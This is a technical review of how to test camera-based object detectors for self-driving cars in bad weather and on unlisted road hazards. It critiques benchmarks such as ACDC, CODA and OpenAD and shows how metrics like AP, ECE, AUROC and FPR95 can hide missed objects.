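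DETR, an early transformer-based detector, had the lowest index. Its mAP in clear weather was also less than half that of YOLO11m, which suggests a problem unrelated to the weather. All five detectors were trained with the same learning rate and number of passes, and those settings may have suited DETR badly. The result is therefore weak evidence against transformer-based detectors in general, particularly since *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found that transformer backbones did well.

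The averages hide large differences between classes. Each cell below gives the range of drops across the five detectors, followed by the number of objects in the test.

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0–11% (2,134) | 6–15% (7,197) | 0–0.5% (2,371) | 22–34% (2,000) |
| Person | 9–13% (238) | 21–27% (1,826) | 1–11% (778) | 35–49% (829) |
| Truck | 0–12% (401) | 2–39% (553) | 24–40% (173) | 73–91% (22) |
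| Bus | 0% (23) | 51–68% (200) | 45–66% (68) | 77–88% (57) |

Buses did worst overall. The training images contained 139,549 cars and only 2,732 buses, which is a more likely reason for the difference between the two classes than the one Mahin and colleagues give. They attribute the good results for cars to the cars' size and distinctive structure, but buses are even larger.

Some of these counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. Faster R-CNN found 17 of the 23 buses in fog, or 74%. Even if the 23 buses were independent, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 88%. At night there were only 22 trucks, so one detection more or less changes recall by about 4.5 points.

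Classes with few objects also strongly affect the overall score. The mAP weights each class equally, so half of the night score comes from buses and trucks, which make up only 79 of the 2,908 objects. On cars and people alone, YOLO11m's night score falls by 27% instead of 54%. Both figures are valid, since failing to see a bus at night is a serious fault, but the larger one depends heavily on those 79 vehicles. Mahin and colleagues also trained with a single random seed, so it is unknown how much the results would change if the detectors were retrained.

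The study uses 1,661 rain images, but ACDC's 2021 release has only 1,000 in total, and the study gives no source for the rest. Until someone explains the difference, the rain results deserve less trust than the others.

### The dataset changes along with the weather

The clear-weather baseline comes from BDD100K and the bad-weather scores come from ACDC, so the drops reflect both the weather and the change of dataset. BDD100K was recorded on American roads and ACDC on Swiss ones, with different cameras, vehicles and rules for drawing boxes.

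Training on one dataset and testing on another could make the effect of bad weather look larger than it is. For their tests on real images, Michaelis and colleagues used BDD100K for both. A Faster R-CNN trained on clear images scored 27.8 on clear test images, 27.6 on rainy ones (often just wet roads) and 23.6 on snowy ones. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night, a drop of 28%. Mahin and colleagues report a 50% drop at night for their Faster R-CNN. The two studies use different classes and IoU rules, so the difference between these drops is only weak evidence that the change of dataset caused part of the loss.

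The change could also hide some of fog's effect on detection, which seemed small. The clear test images contain about 11 cars each, while the foggy ACDC images contain about four, and emptier scenes have fewer of the distant and half-hidden cars that are hard to detect.

Also testing the detectors on ACDC's paired clear images would have separated much of the effect of weather from the effect of changing datasets, although the two images in each pair show different traffic. An assessor who receives results like these should ask for that test.

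### How AP can stay steady while misses rise

The planner receives only the boxes with scores above the confidence threshold. AP depends only on the order of the scores. If fog lowers every score by the same proportion, AP stays the same, but the planner receives fewer boxes.

The six "car" boxes from the first section show this. There were five real cars, one of which the detector never boxed. Suppose fog multiplies each score by 0.6:

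| What is in the box | Score in clear air | Score in fog |
|---|---|---|
| car | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| car | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| mattress | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| car | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| a shadow | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| car | 0.40 | 0.24 |

AP is 0.68 in both cases. With the threshold at 0.50, the detector reports three of the five cars in clear air and two in fog, so recall drops from 0.60 to 0.40. If the fog also removes the shadow, so that the detector no longer boxes it, the fourth car ranks below one false box instead of two. AP then rises to 0.72, even though the planner still receives only two cars.

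The trucks in the foggy ACDC images follow this pattern. YOLO11m's AP for trucks rose from 0.634 in clear images to 0.659 in fog, which the study records as a drop of zero. Precision also rose, from 0.67 to 0.83, but recall fell from 0.59 to 0.49. The detector found 197 of the 401 trucks, whereas at its clear-weather recall it would have found about 236. Someone looking only at AP would not notice these missed trucks. The clear and foggy images come from different datasets, so the weather may not account for the whole difference.

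Mahin and colleagues do not state the confidence threshold they used to calculate precision and recall, which makes the detectors hard to compare. In fog, DETR found 125 of the 238 people, more than any YOLO detector, despite having the lowest mAP and index. Only 38% of its "person" boxes were correct, compared with 72% for YOLO11m. DETR may have run at a lower threshold, or it may produce many false boxes at any threshold.

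The developer should therefore keep the threshold at the value the vehicle will use and report how many objects of each class the detector finds and misses in each condition. Lowering the threshold in fog would recover some of the lost boxes but add false alarms. The later section on setting thresholds discusses this trade-off.

### Calibration error

A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. Of all the boxes that score about 0.80, about 80% should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts the boxes into bins by score and takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct boxes in each bin. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of boxes:

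ECE = sum over bins of (boxes in bin ÷ all boxes) × |share correct − average score|

An ECE of 0 is perfect. Mahin and colleagues found values between 0.013 and 0.021 for the YOLO detectors across all conditions. Faster R-CNN's ECE was 0.20 in clear weather and up to 0.28 in rain, while DETR's rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. At night, no more than 35% of DETR's boxes in any class were correct, so its confidence scores were almost certainly far too high. A planner that trusted those scores would brake for many objects that are not there.

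For all three YOLO detectors, the ECE was lower in every bad-weather condition than in clear weather. It improved even at night, when mAP fell by more than half. These results are less reassuring than they look, because ECE covers only the boxes that a detector produces, so a missed pedestrian does not affect it.

Many low-scoring boxes can also hide miscalibration among the high-scoring ones. Suppose a detector produces 1,000 boxes, of which 900 have an average score of 0.02. If 18 of those 900 are correct, their average score matches the fraction correct. The other 100 have an average score of 0.80, but only 60 are correct, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, about the same as for the YOLO detectors, although the scores are much too high for the boxes that would reach the planner. An assessor should ask for the ECE of the boxes above the deployed threshold, together with recall.

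### Finding the point where detection first fails

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) measure how bad conditions can get before detection fails, which tests at fixed severities do not show. They run the detector on a clear image and record the class and position of the object it recognises best. They then add a synthetic effect, such as fog, in steps of 2.5% from 0 to 100% strength. The first-failure intensity is the lowest strength at which the class changes or the box no longer overlaps the original one enough. The final score is the average of this intensity over all images.

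They tested four detectors on 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, with seven effects. Higher numbers mean that detection lasted longer.

| Effect | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Rain | 62.1% | 40.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Snow | 36.5% | 15.1% | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| Darkening | 98.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| All seven effects | 71.9% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 39.6% |

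Detectron2 is a software library that contains many detectors, so the name does not identify the one they tested.

This method is useful because it gives a limit, which an assessor needs to decide when a vehicle may drive itself. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN is dangerous above 70% fog. But 70% is an average, with a standard deviation of 18 points. If the failure points follow a bell curve, the detector has failed on about one in six images by the time fog reaches 52%, and on half by 70%. A safety limit should be based on early failures, for example the degradation strength at which the detector has failed on 1% of images, and 100 images are too few to estimate that.

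The percentages also have no physical meaning. Pettersen and Zhu say that testers would have to convert fog strength into visibility, and rain strength into millimetres per hour, before they could use the limits in practice. For fog, a tester could avoid this by running the same search on the fog formula from the previous section, increasing β in small steps. The result would be a visibility in metres.

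Some of the measured failures may come from the simulation. The detectors' confidence dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% snow and then rose again as the snow got heavier, which would not happen in a real snowstorm. Because a detector may fail at one strength and recover at a higher one, testers have to try every step in order. A faster search that repeatedly halves the range could miss the first failure.

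The pass criterion is also lenient. The method compares the detector's output on the degraded image with its output on the clear one, so an object it missed in the clear image never counts as a failure, and an unchanged wrong label counts as a success. Only the best-recognised object matters, so a detector can pass if it still detects one large car in front but misses every pedestrian.

Tests on artificially darkened images can give a misleading picture of how detectors perform at night. All four detectors kept finding one easy object until the image was darkened by about 90%, which Pettersen and Zhu take as a sign that they work well at night. On real night images, the five detectors tested by Mahin and colleagues lost at least half their mAP, and the Faster R-CNN found only 323 of 829 people. Dimming a daytime photograph does not add headlamp glare, sensor noise or deep shadows, and success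 with one easy object is weak evidence of how well a detector finds harder ones.

### Training for degraded images

Developers can make a detector more robust by changing its training images, for example by adding repainted copies. Michaelis and colleagues did this in the experiments described in the previous section. On COCO, it raised mPC from 18.2 to 20.4 but lowered the clean score from 36.3 to 34.6.

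The gain grew with the strength of the corruption. Here are the scores on Foggy Cityscapes, with β converted to visibility:

| Training images | Clear | 600 m | 300 m | 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 |
| Repainted | 28.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 |

The detector lost almost half its score at 150 m with ordinary training, but only a little over a quarter when trained on both kinds of image. The scores in the first two rows change order somewhere between 300 m and 150 m, so which of those two detectors is better depends on the thickest fog the vehicle may drive in.

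The repainting method uses none of the test corruptions. Training on simulated weather is more direct, but it can teach a detector to cope with the simulation instead of real weather. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier work in which training an image classifier on one type of corruption did not help it with others.

Pettersen and Zhu gave a detector for racing-track cones extra training on the seven simulated weather effects, which raised its average first-failure intensity from 83.9% to 89.6%. Most of the gain came from brightening and sun flare, with sun flare rising from 65% to 92.5%. Two further rounds of training, one of them with real bad-weather images, brought no more improvement overall. In snow, the original detector reached 72.4%, while the best retrained version reached 69.7%. The extra training also added images of previously scarce orange cones, so the weather images may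 not account for all of the improvement. The test used the same seven effects as the training, so the results do not show how the detector would handle a condition it had never seen.

### Objects that these tests leave out

These tests count only objects from classes the detector was trained to detect. Mahin and colleagues count cars, buses, trucks and people. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* relies almost entirely on COCO's 80 classes. Pettersen and Zhu start with an object that the detector has already recognised. A mattress in the lane has no label in any of these tests, so missing it doesn't lower a detector's score.

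If fog stops the detector from mislabeling the mattress as a car, AP for cars can even rise, for the reason given in the first section.

An assessor also cannot assume that bad weather reduces detection of a mattress by the same proportion as detection of cars. At night in the ACDC test, AP fell by at most 34% for cars, which had 139,549 training examples, and by at least 77% for buses, which had 2,732. If having fewer examples is part of the reason, detection may decline even more for objects with no labelled examples. Measuring that decline requires test images in which those objects are labelled.

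## Measuring unlisted objects in clear images

Testing in clear weather gives a baseline. Without one, the tester can't tell whether a detector that misses most mattresses in fog would miss just as many on a sunny day. The baseline depends heavily on which objects the tester counts as unlisted, and on whether the score includes objects that the detector never boxed.

### Deciding which objects are unlisted

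Whether an object is unlisted depends on the detector's class list, so the tester has to compare every label in the test set with that list. Published tests often use the same split between listed and unlisted classes for all detectors. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a driving test set with 34 classes. It treats pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks, trams and tricycles as common and everything else as "novel", including buses, motorcycles and traffic signs. A detector trained on BDD100K has those last three on its list, so part of its score on "novel" objects comes from classes it was trained to find.

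Some objects do not fit a class list neatly. A workable rule is to count an object as familiar if the people who labelled the training images were instructed to box it under a listed class.

| Object | Decision |
|---|---|
| Overturned truck | Familiar, because it is still a truck. Report it separately as an unusual example, since the detector has probably seen few trucks on their side. |
| Child on a scooter | Familiar if the instructions count people on scooters as pedestrians or riders. Count child and scooter as one object and accept either label. |
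| Trailer with no vehicle attached | Familiar if "trailer" is a class or the instructions count trailers as trucks. Otherwise unlisted. |

If the instructions are missing or don't cover an object, the training images may show how labellers treated similar objects. If the answer is still unclear, the tester can leave the object out of both counts and report how many objects were left out this way. The tester should make these decisions before first running the detector, to avoid the temptation to move difficult objects to whichever count improves the result.

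Lost and Found, an early dataset of small road hazards, draws a loose boundary between anomalies and training classes. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OoDIS*, call some of the dataset's labels questionable because they include bicycles and children as anomalies. A detector that correctly labels such a child "pedestrian" could lose points.

### Which unlisted objects are hazards

Li and colleagues include an object in CODA only if it blocks, or is about to block, a path the vehicle could take. This rule excludes roadside trees and buildings, as well as unlisted objects that are not hazards, such as a mattress in a front garden. It can include a dog about to step off the pavement.

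Other test sets use different rules for which objects count. RoadObstacle21 counts only objects on the drivable area, while its sister set, RoadAnomaly21, counts unusual objects anywhere in the image. A detector's recall therefore measures something different on each set.

The tester can mark the vehicle's lane and the neighbouring lanes in each image, and add a strip on either side for people, animals and anything else that may move into the road. The tester should count unlisted objects outside this area separately, but can still use them to check whether the detector gives unlisted objects labels from its training classes.

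### The available test sets

Nekrasov and colleagues combined three older road datasets into one benchmark, OoDIS, and drew a separate outline and box for each object. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) labelled unusual objects in five large driving datasets for *OpenAD*. The table gives the sizes of both sets and their main predecessors.

| Test set | Images | Unusual objects | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
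| Lost and Found | 112 scenes | About 200 | Small objects that the makers placed on the road |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 test, 100 validation | About 440 in the test images | Mostly lost cargo, relabelled from Lost and Found |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 test, 10 validation | 739 in the test images | Animals and other unusual objects in photos from the web |
| RoadObstacle21 | 412 test, 30 validation | 557 in the test images | Mostly small objects placed on the road |
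| CODA | 1,500 | 5,937, over 90% of them "novel" | Traffic cones, bollards, barriers, dogs, prams and others |
| OpenAD | 2,000 scenes | 6,597, plus 13,164 common ones | 206 classes, including open manholes and fallen cables |

RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 form the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. Like Fishyscapes, it originally came with pixel masks, which mark which pixels belong to unusual objects but do not separate one object from the next. RoadAnomaly21's masks contained 262 connected regions. The count rose to 739 after Nekrasov and colleagues separated the objects, partly because a flock of sheep had counted as one region.

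Scores based on pixels also favour large objects. If an image contains a fallen wardrobe that covers 10,000 pixels and a distant tyre that covers 100, a method that finds only the wardrobe has found 99% of the unusual pixels but only half of the hazards.

CODA consists of unstaged images from ordinary driving. Its largest part, 1,057 images, comes from ONCE, a Chinese dataset of a million scenes. Li and colleagues removed the ground from the lidar measurements, grouped the remaining points into objects, and projected these onto the camera images as candidate boxes. They then discarded candidates that a segmentation model classified as background, such as walls and bushes, and candidates that an existing detector recognised as common objects. This left about 10% of the scenes for people to check.

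The procedure saves a great deal of work, but it affects the result. An existing detector had removed the objects it could recognise, so the remaining examples of common classes are harder to detect than average. Removing the ground also removes flat objects. Xia and colleagues note that lidar alone cannot detect cables or nails close to the road surface, so they searched the camera images for these with a multimodal language model.

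Cones and barriers dominate CODA, so an average over its objects is not a reliable measure of how well a detector finds mattresses or deer. Nekrasov and colleagues describe CODA's objects as fairly close to normal traffic, and those in OoDIS as more remote from it. Rain appears in 4% of CODA's images and 9% were taken at night, but the tester can remove these for a clear baseline.

### CODA's results from 2022

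Li and colleagues measured average recall (AR), which is recall averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. They chose recall because CODA labels only selected objects, so a detector would lose precision for correctly boxing an unlabeled parked car.

The best average recall was 12.8%, from a RetinaNet trained on BDD100K. It changes a good deal with the way of counting:

| What counts | RetinaNet's recall |
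|---|---|
| All CODA objects, averaged over IoU thresholds | 12.8% |
| All CODA objects, IoU of at least 0.50 | 23.2% |
| All CODA objects, averaged, at most ten boxes per image | 4.8% |
| "Novel" objects only, averaged | 9.7% |
| "Novel" objects only, IoU of at least 0.50 | 17.7% |

In the first three rows, any box on the object counts as a detection, whatever its label, so a traffic cone labeled as a pedestrian is a success. The 12.8% therefore measures how often the detector put a box on an object, and the share of objects it also labeled correctly must be lower.

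RetinaNet may lead only because it produces more boxes. When trained on SODA10M, another driving dataset, it produced 86 boxes per image, while Cascade R-CNN produced 21. When Li and colleagues allowed only ten boxes per image, the two had almost the same average recall, 5.4% and 5.5%.

Many objects were also counted as missed even though the detector had drawn a box in roughly the right place. On the large objects in one part of CODA, a Faster R-CNN had a recall of 8.3% at an IoU threshold of 0.50 and 28.8% at 0.30. A planner could still brake for a box that fits badly. The choice of threshold matters most for thin objects. If a distant plank is 4 pixels high and the detector's box is the right size but 2 pixels too low, the IoU is only 0.33.

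All these detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of what a current detector can do. They still show that scores on common classes can overstate how well a detector finds unlisted objects. The same RetinaNet had an average recall of 40.4% on BDD100K's own validation images.

### Results on OoDIS and OpenAD

On OoDIS, Nekrasov and colleagues tested three methods that first look for unusual regions in the image and then divide them into objects. The best, UGainS, uses the general segmentation model SAM to outline the objects. Its AP for boxes was 11.1 out of 100, compared with 1.2 and 0.2 for the other two. UGainS made about 12 predictions per image, many of them false, but its average recall was 41%, so it found considerably more objects than the low AP suggests.

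Object size made a large difference. For outlines, at an IoU threshold of 0.50, UGainS had an AP of 55.3 on objects of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels and 19.9 on smaller ones. An object's width or height in pixels is the camera's focal length in pixels times the real width or height, divided by the object's distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the near side of a mattress lying flat, 1.4 metres wide and 0.2 metres thick, measures 112 by 16 pixels at 25 metres, or about 1,800 in total. At 50 metres it measures 56 by 8, or about 450, which puts it in the size group where UGainS had an AP of 19.9.

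OpenAD has a stricter definition of success. A box must be in the right place and have a label close in meaning to the correct one, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images and text. Xia and colleagues tested detectors trained on fixed classes from nuScenes, a driving dataset, and text-prompted detectors, which look for whatever classes the user names. "Unseen" objects belong to classes without labels in nuScenes.

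| Detector | AR, all of OpenAD | AR, seen classes in nuScenes scenes | AR, unseen classes in nuScenes scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World v2 (text-prompted) | 23.5% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| Co-DETR (fixed classes) | 27.8% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| Both combined | 34.4% | 46.7% | 10.1% |

Co-DETR was almost certain to score 0.0% on unseen objects because it had no way to name them correctly, but it may still have drawn boxes around them. A detector that put an "unknown" box around every open manhole would probably score little better, even though a planner could use those boxes to avoid them all. For a safety assessment, the tester should therefore rescore the boxes by position alone and assess naming separately.

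YOLO-World scores low on unseen classes, even with up to 300 predictions per image. Xia and colleagues report that text-prompted detectors often drew boxes around things irrelevant to driving, such as the sky, or around several parts of one object. Combining the two kinds of detector kept most of the strengths of each.

These results date from 2024. Nekrasov and colleagues accept new entries on a public website and keep the test labels private, and Xia and colleagues host an online challenge. An assessor should check the current entries in both before calling any method the best available.

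### When a model has seen the "unseen" objects

A class that nuScenes does not label can still appear in a model's other training data. YOLO-World and similar detectors are trained on large collections of images and text, which very likely include manholes, prams and cows. Their results on OpenAD's unseen classes therefore show how well that training transfers to road scenes, but not how the detectors would handle an object absent from all their training data.

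The difficulty also affects detectors that do not use text prompts. Nekrasov and colleagues allow entrants to use COCO images as examples of anomalies, provided that they do not train on the actual unusual objects in the test. COCO contains labelled cows and sheep, and both animals appear in RoadAnomaly21. Even the ordinary detectors in the CODA test started from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which include many breeds of dog. That network had been trained to recognise dogs, though not to draw boxes around them, before the detectors were trained on road images.

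Another concern with RoadAnomaly21 is that its images come from the web, so a model trained on web images may have already seen them.

An assessor can ask the developer for every dataset used at any stage of training, then record whether each test object's class is on the detector's list and whether similar objects appeared anywhere in the training data. For large web collections, the assessor will often be able to say only that similar objects probably appeared. In those cases, the cleanest evidence comes from new photographs of deliberately odd objects, such as a home-made cart or a pile of mixed rubbish, taken after the developer finished training. If these photographs are kept private, they can be used again to test the next version.

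### AUROC and FPR95

In much of the research on unlisted objects, methods only assign an "unknown" score to boxes that a detector has already reported. Ammar and colleagues (2024) distinguish this task from locating unknown objects.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two figures that summarise how well such a score works. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown box gets a higher "unknown" score than a randomly chosen familiar one. For example, if three familiar boxes score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unknown boxes score 0.5 and 0.9, the unknown box scores higher in five of the six unknown-familiar pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1.

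FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that flags 95% of the unknown boxes. It is the share of familiar boxes that are also flagged, so lower is better. Some papers reverse the roles of the two groups. Montoya and colleagues, for example, set the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar boxes, and their FPR95 is the share of unknown boxes that are also accepted as familiar.

The same scores can give different FPR95 values under the two definitions. For example, with 1,000 familiar boxes and 40 unknown ones, a threshold that flags 38 of the unknown boxes might also flag 250 familiar ones, for an FPR95 of 25%. A threshold that accepts 950 of the familiar boxes might also accept 12 unknown ones, for an FPR95 of 30%. An assessor comparing two papers has to check which definition each one uses.

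Under either definition, the calculation leaves out objects that the detector did not box. Suppose a test set contains 100 unlisted objects. The detector boxes 40 of them, and the score flags 38 of those boxes. The flagging rate is 38/40 = 95%, but the system has found only 38 of the 100 objects.

Suppose another detector boxes 80 of the objects and its score flags 64 of those. Its flagging rate is lower, at 80%, but it finds 26 more objects. Someone who compares only the flagging rates, or AUROC and FPR95, could choose the detector that misses more hazards.

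### Familiar objects in "unknown" test sets

AUROC and FPR95 also depend on whether the test images are truly free of the training classes. The usual benchmark comes from the 2022 paper on VOS, a method that trains a detector with artificial outliers. Researchers train a detector on Pascal VOC or BDD100K and run it on photos from COCO and OpenImages that supposedly contain none of its classes. They count every box the detector draws in these photos as a mistake, without checking what it contains.

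In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) report that up to 13% of the objects in these photos belong to familiar classes. If the detector correctly identifies a car in one of the photos, the benchmark records an error, so a detector that is better at finding cars gets more of these false errors.

Suppose, for example, that a detector produces 1,000 boxes in the "unknown" photos, and 130 of them contain familiar objects. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar boxes, or about 124 of the 130. If it accepts 400 boxes in total, the reported FPR95 is 40% by the definition that Montoya and colleagues use. But only 276 of the 870 boxes without a familiar object were accepted, so the correct figure is 32%.

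Wu and colleagues describe the 13% in one place as a share of the objects in the test sets, and in another as a share of the objects detected in them. Detectors find familiar objects more easily than others, so the share among detected objects should be higher than the share among all objects. The calculation above uses detected objects.

The audit also found the opposite fault. The "familiar" photos that researchers use to set the threshold contain unlabelled unknown objects, including penguins and camels. Suppose a detector produces 1,000 boxes in these photos and 20 of them contain such animals. The rules allow the score to flag 5% of the boxes, or 50. If it correctly flags the 20 animals, they use up part of that allowance, and it can flag only 30 of the 980 familiar boxes. The threshold becomes more lenient than intended and lets more unknown objects through later. (Wu and colleagues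 also propose a way to train detectors to ignore unknown objects, which the section on adding an output for unknown objects discusses.)

Montoya and colleagues found similar faults in the same benchmark. They counted 106 "unknown" images that contained people or parts of people, and 142 that contained dining tables, which are a class in Pascal VOC. The original labellers had marked the spoons, glasses and food but not the table beneath them. Test sets for image classifiers have the same problem, sometimes far worse. *In or Out?* (2023) reports that more than half of the images in some of these sets contain a familiar object.

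The audit covered everyday photos, so its 13% figure does not apply to CODA or OoDIS. An assessor can check any test set with little effort by drawing a random sample of 200 "unknown" objects and having two people compare each with the detector's class list. The assessor should also look through a sample of complete images for unlabelled objects, because checking the existing labels will not reveal them.

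### Counting the objects that have no box

Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images by hand and added new ones to create FindMeIfYouCan, a benchmark of 7,767 photos. For detectors trained on Pascal VOC, they divided the photos by how closely the unknown objects resemble familiar ones. A zebra is "near" because it looks like a horse, and objects without such a counterpart are "far". They call the photos for detectors trained on BDD100K "farther", because everyday scenes of food or animals have little in common with road traffic.

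They kept AUROC and FPR95 but also reported the counts described in the first section as shares of all labelled unknown objects. Unknown recall is the share that the detector marks "unknown", and normalised open-set error is the share that it gives a familiar label. Unknown precision is the share of "unknown" boxes that match a labelled unknown object. A version of AP summarises unknown precision and recall over all thresholds.

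The table shows results on the COCO photos for several combinations of detector and scoring method. GEN calculates its score from the class scores, while LaRD and Mahalanobis compare the network's internal features with those of familiar objects. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the two columns before it.

| Detector and scoring method | Photos | AUROC | FPR95 | Marked "unknown" | Given a familiar label | No matching box |
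|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (Pascal VOC), GEN | Near | 0.87 | 45% | 26% | 14% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN (Pascal VOC), GEN | Far | 0.85 | 55% | 11% | 9% | 80% |
| Faster R-CNN (BDD100K), LaRD | Farther | 0.97 | 16% | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| RT-DETR (BDD100K), Mahalanobis | Farther | 0.99 | 5% | 25% | 0.2% | 75% |

The Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K has an AUROC of 0.97 but found only 4% of the unknown objects. Its AUROC is high because the score separated the few boxes it drew on unknown objects very well from the boxes on familiar objects. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, has a similar AUROC and found six times as many unknown objects.

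The last column is approximate. A scoring method can change a box's label but cannot add or remove a box, so the share of unknown objects with a box should be the same for every method used with the same detector. But for the Faster R-CNN on the near photos, that share varies between about 40% and 45%, so differences of a few points in the last column mean little.

Across all detectors, unlisted objects that resemble a training class (near objects) were easier to find than those that do not (far objects), but they were also more likely to receive a familiar label. Image classifiers usually show the opposite pattern, with near objects harder to recognise as unknown. Montoya and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from localisation, since a detector trained on horses is likely to put a box on a zebra. A test full of objects resembling vehicles and people will therefore probably overestimate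 recall for hazards such as mattresses and planks.

AUROC and FPR95 had some use. Across all the results, they correlated moderately (0.56 to 0.70 in absolute value) with most of the added measures, but not with unknown precision. Unknown precision was low for the BDD100K detectors, at 21% for the Faster R-CNN in the table and 33% for RT-DETR. As Montoya and colleagues point out, some of the apparent false alarms may be real objects that nobody labelled, so the true precision could be higher.

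The recall figures depend on the confidence threshold and come from everyday photos, so they do not estimate what these detectors would miss on the road. They are still strong evidence that AUROC alone cannot replace recall.

### Figures to ask for

An assessor should ask for three main figures, all measured at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use: the recall of unlisted hazards, the share of those hazards labelled as a listed class, and the number of false alarms per image. Recall should be reported twice, once counting hazards that get any box and once counting only those marked "unknown", because a detector without an "unknown" output always scores zero on the second.

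Each figure also needs a breakdown by distance and by size in pixels. Here is an invented example with 200 hazards:

| Distance | Hazards | Marked "unknown" | Given a familiar label | No box | Recall, any box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 m | 80 | 50 | 18 | 12 | 85% |
| 30 to 60 m | 70 | 26 | 14 | 30 | 57% |
| 60 to 100 m | 50 | 6 | 6 | 38 | 24% |
| All | 200 | 82 | 38 | 80 | 60% |

The detector's overall recall is 60%, but in the row for 60 to 100 metres it boxes only 12 of 50 hazards, or 24%. That row matters most at 80 km/h, because a vehicle that reacts within a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 63 metres to stop. With only 50 hazards, the true recall at this range could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%, even if the hazards are independent, so the tester would need more hazards at this range before relying on the figure.

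CODA and OpenAD include lidar data, so testers can break down results by object distance. RoadAnomaly21 has no lidar data because its photos come from the web, so the only practical breakdown is by object size in pixels. For thin or distant objects, testers should report recall at an IoU threshold of 0.30 as well as the usual 0.50.

The best images for counting false alarms are ordinary clear driving images that people have checked for unlabelled objects. CODA is unsuitable because most of its ordinary objects have no labels. The count should include every box in the vehicle's path that contains no real object, whether its label is "unknown" or "car". At ten images a second, even one false alarm in every hundred images adds up to 360 an hour. Many of these may come from the same shadow in successive images, so the tester should also count the separate events and record how long each one lasts.

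## Testing unlisted objects in degraded images

Testers have to measure how well a detector finds unlisted objects, such as mattresses, in fog, because they cannot work it out from results for familiar objects in clear images and fog and for unlisted objects in clear images. In an invented example, a detector finds 90% of familiar objects and 40% of unlisted ones in clear images, and 75% of familiar objects in fog. Its recall for unlisted objects in fog will be 25% if fog lowers recall by the same number of percentage points for both groups, 33% if both groups keep the same share of their clear-image recall, and 18% if fog divides the odds of detection by the same amount for both. The three known results are consistent with all of these figures.

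### How to compare the losses

Suppose the tester measures 20% recall for unlisted objects in fog. The odds of detection are the number of objects found for each one missed, so 90% recall means odds of 90 to 10, or 9.

| | Recall, clear | Recall, fog | Loss in points | Share retained | Odds, clear | Odds, fog | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 0.90 | 0.75 | 15 | 83% | 9.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
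| Unlisted objects | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 2.7 |

Unlisted objects lose more percentage points of recall and keep a smaller share of it, but the odds of being found fall more for familiar objects. All the figures in the table are correct, so a developer who sees the results first could choose odds and report that fog does no extra harm to unlisted objects. A developer could also do this by accident, because logistic regression, the usual statistical model for outcomes such as "found" and "missed", works in odds. The tester should write down which measure will be used before running the detector.

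For a safety assessment, the loss in points is the best main measure because it shows how many hazards are missed because of fog. Of every 100 unlisted hazards, the detector misses 20 in fog that it would have found in clear air. But a detector that finds only 8% of unlisted hazards in clear air cannot lose more than 8 points, so it would look more robust than the one in the table despite being worse in every condition. The pass mark should therefore apply to recall in fog. Comparing the losses for listed and unlisted objects still helps find the cause. If recall falls by about the same amount for both, the problem is probably the image, and a better camera or backbone may help. If it falls far more for unlisted objects, the developer should look at how the detector handles unfamiliar objects.

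### Filling the four cells

The cleanest design uses every scene twice, once clear and once with a synthetic corruption, and each scene should contain both familiar and unlisted objects. The two kinds of object need to be at similar distances, because fog affects distant objects more. By the fog formula, 61% of the light from an object 25 m away gets through fog with 150 m visibility, but only 22% from an object 75 m away.

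Suppose fog lowers a detector's recall by 5 percentage points at 25 metres and 30 points at 75 metres, for both cars and unlisted hazards. If 80% of the cars but only 30% of the hazards are at 25 metres, and the rest are at 75 metres, recall falls by 10 points for cars and 22.5 for hazards. The difference comes entirely from distance, but it could be mistaken for a greater effect of fog on unlisted objects. On a test track or in a fog chamber, testers can avoid this problem by placing a car and a mattress at the same distances. With existing images, they can compare the two groups within bands of distance and size in pixels.

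The tester should set all thresholds once, on separate clear images, and keep them fixed, including the confidence threshold and any threshold for marking a box "unknown". If the vehicle changes its thresholds in bad weather, the test should change them by the same rule, using only information the vehicle would have.

For every object at every severity, the tester records whether the detector marked the object "unknown", gave it the label of a training class or put no box on it. A mattress at 50 metres might be labelled "unknown" in clear air and "car" in light fog, then missed in thick fog. Recall that counts any box as a detection would be the same in clear air and light fog, although the planner would receive a different label. The records also show which objects the detector misses first as severity increases, and whether performance falls steadily or drops sharply at one severity.

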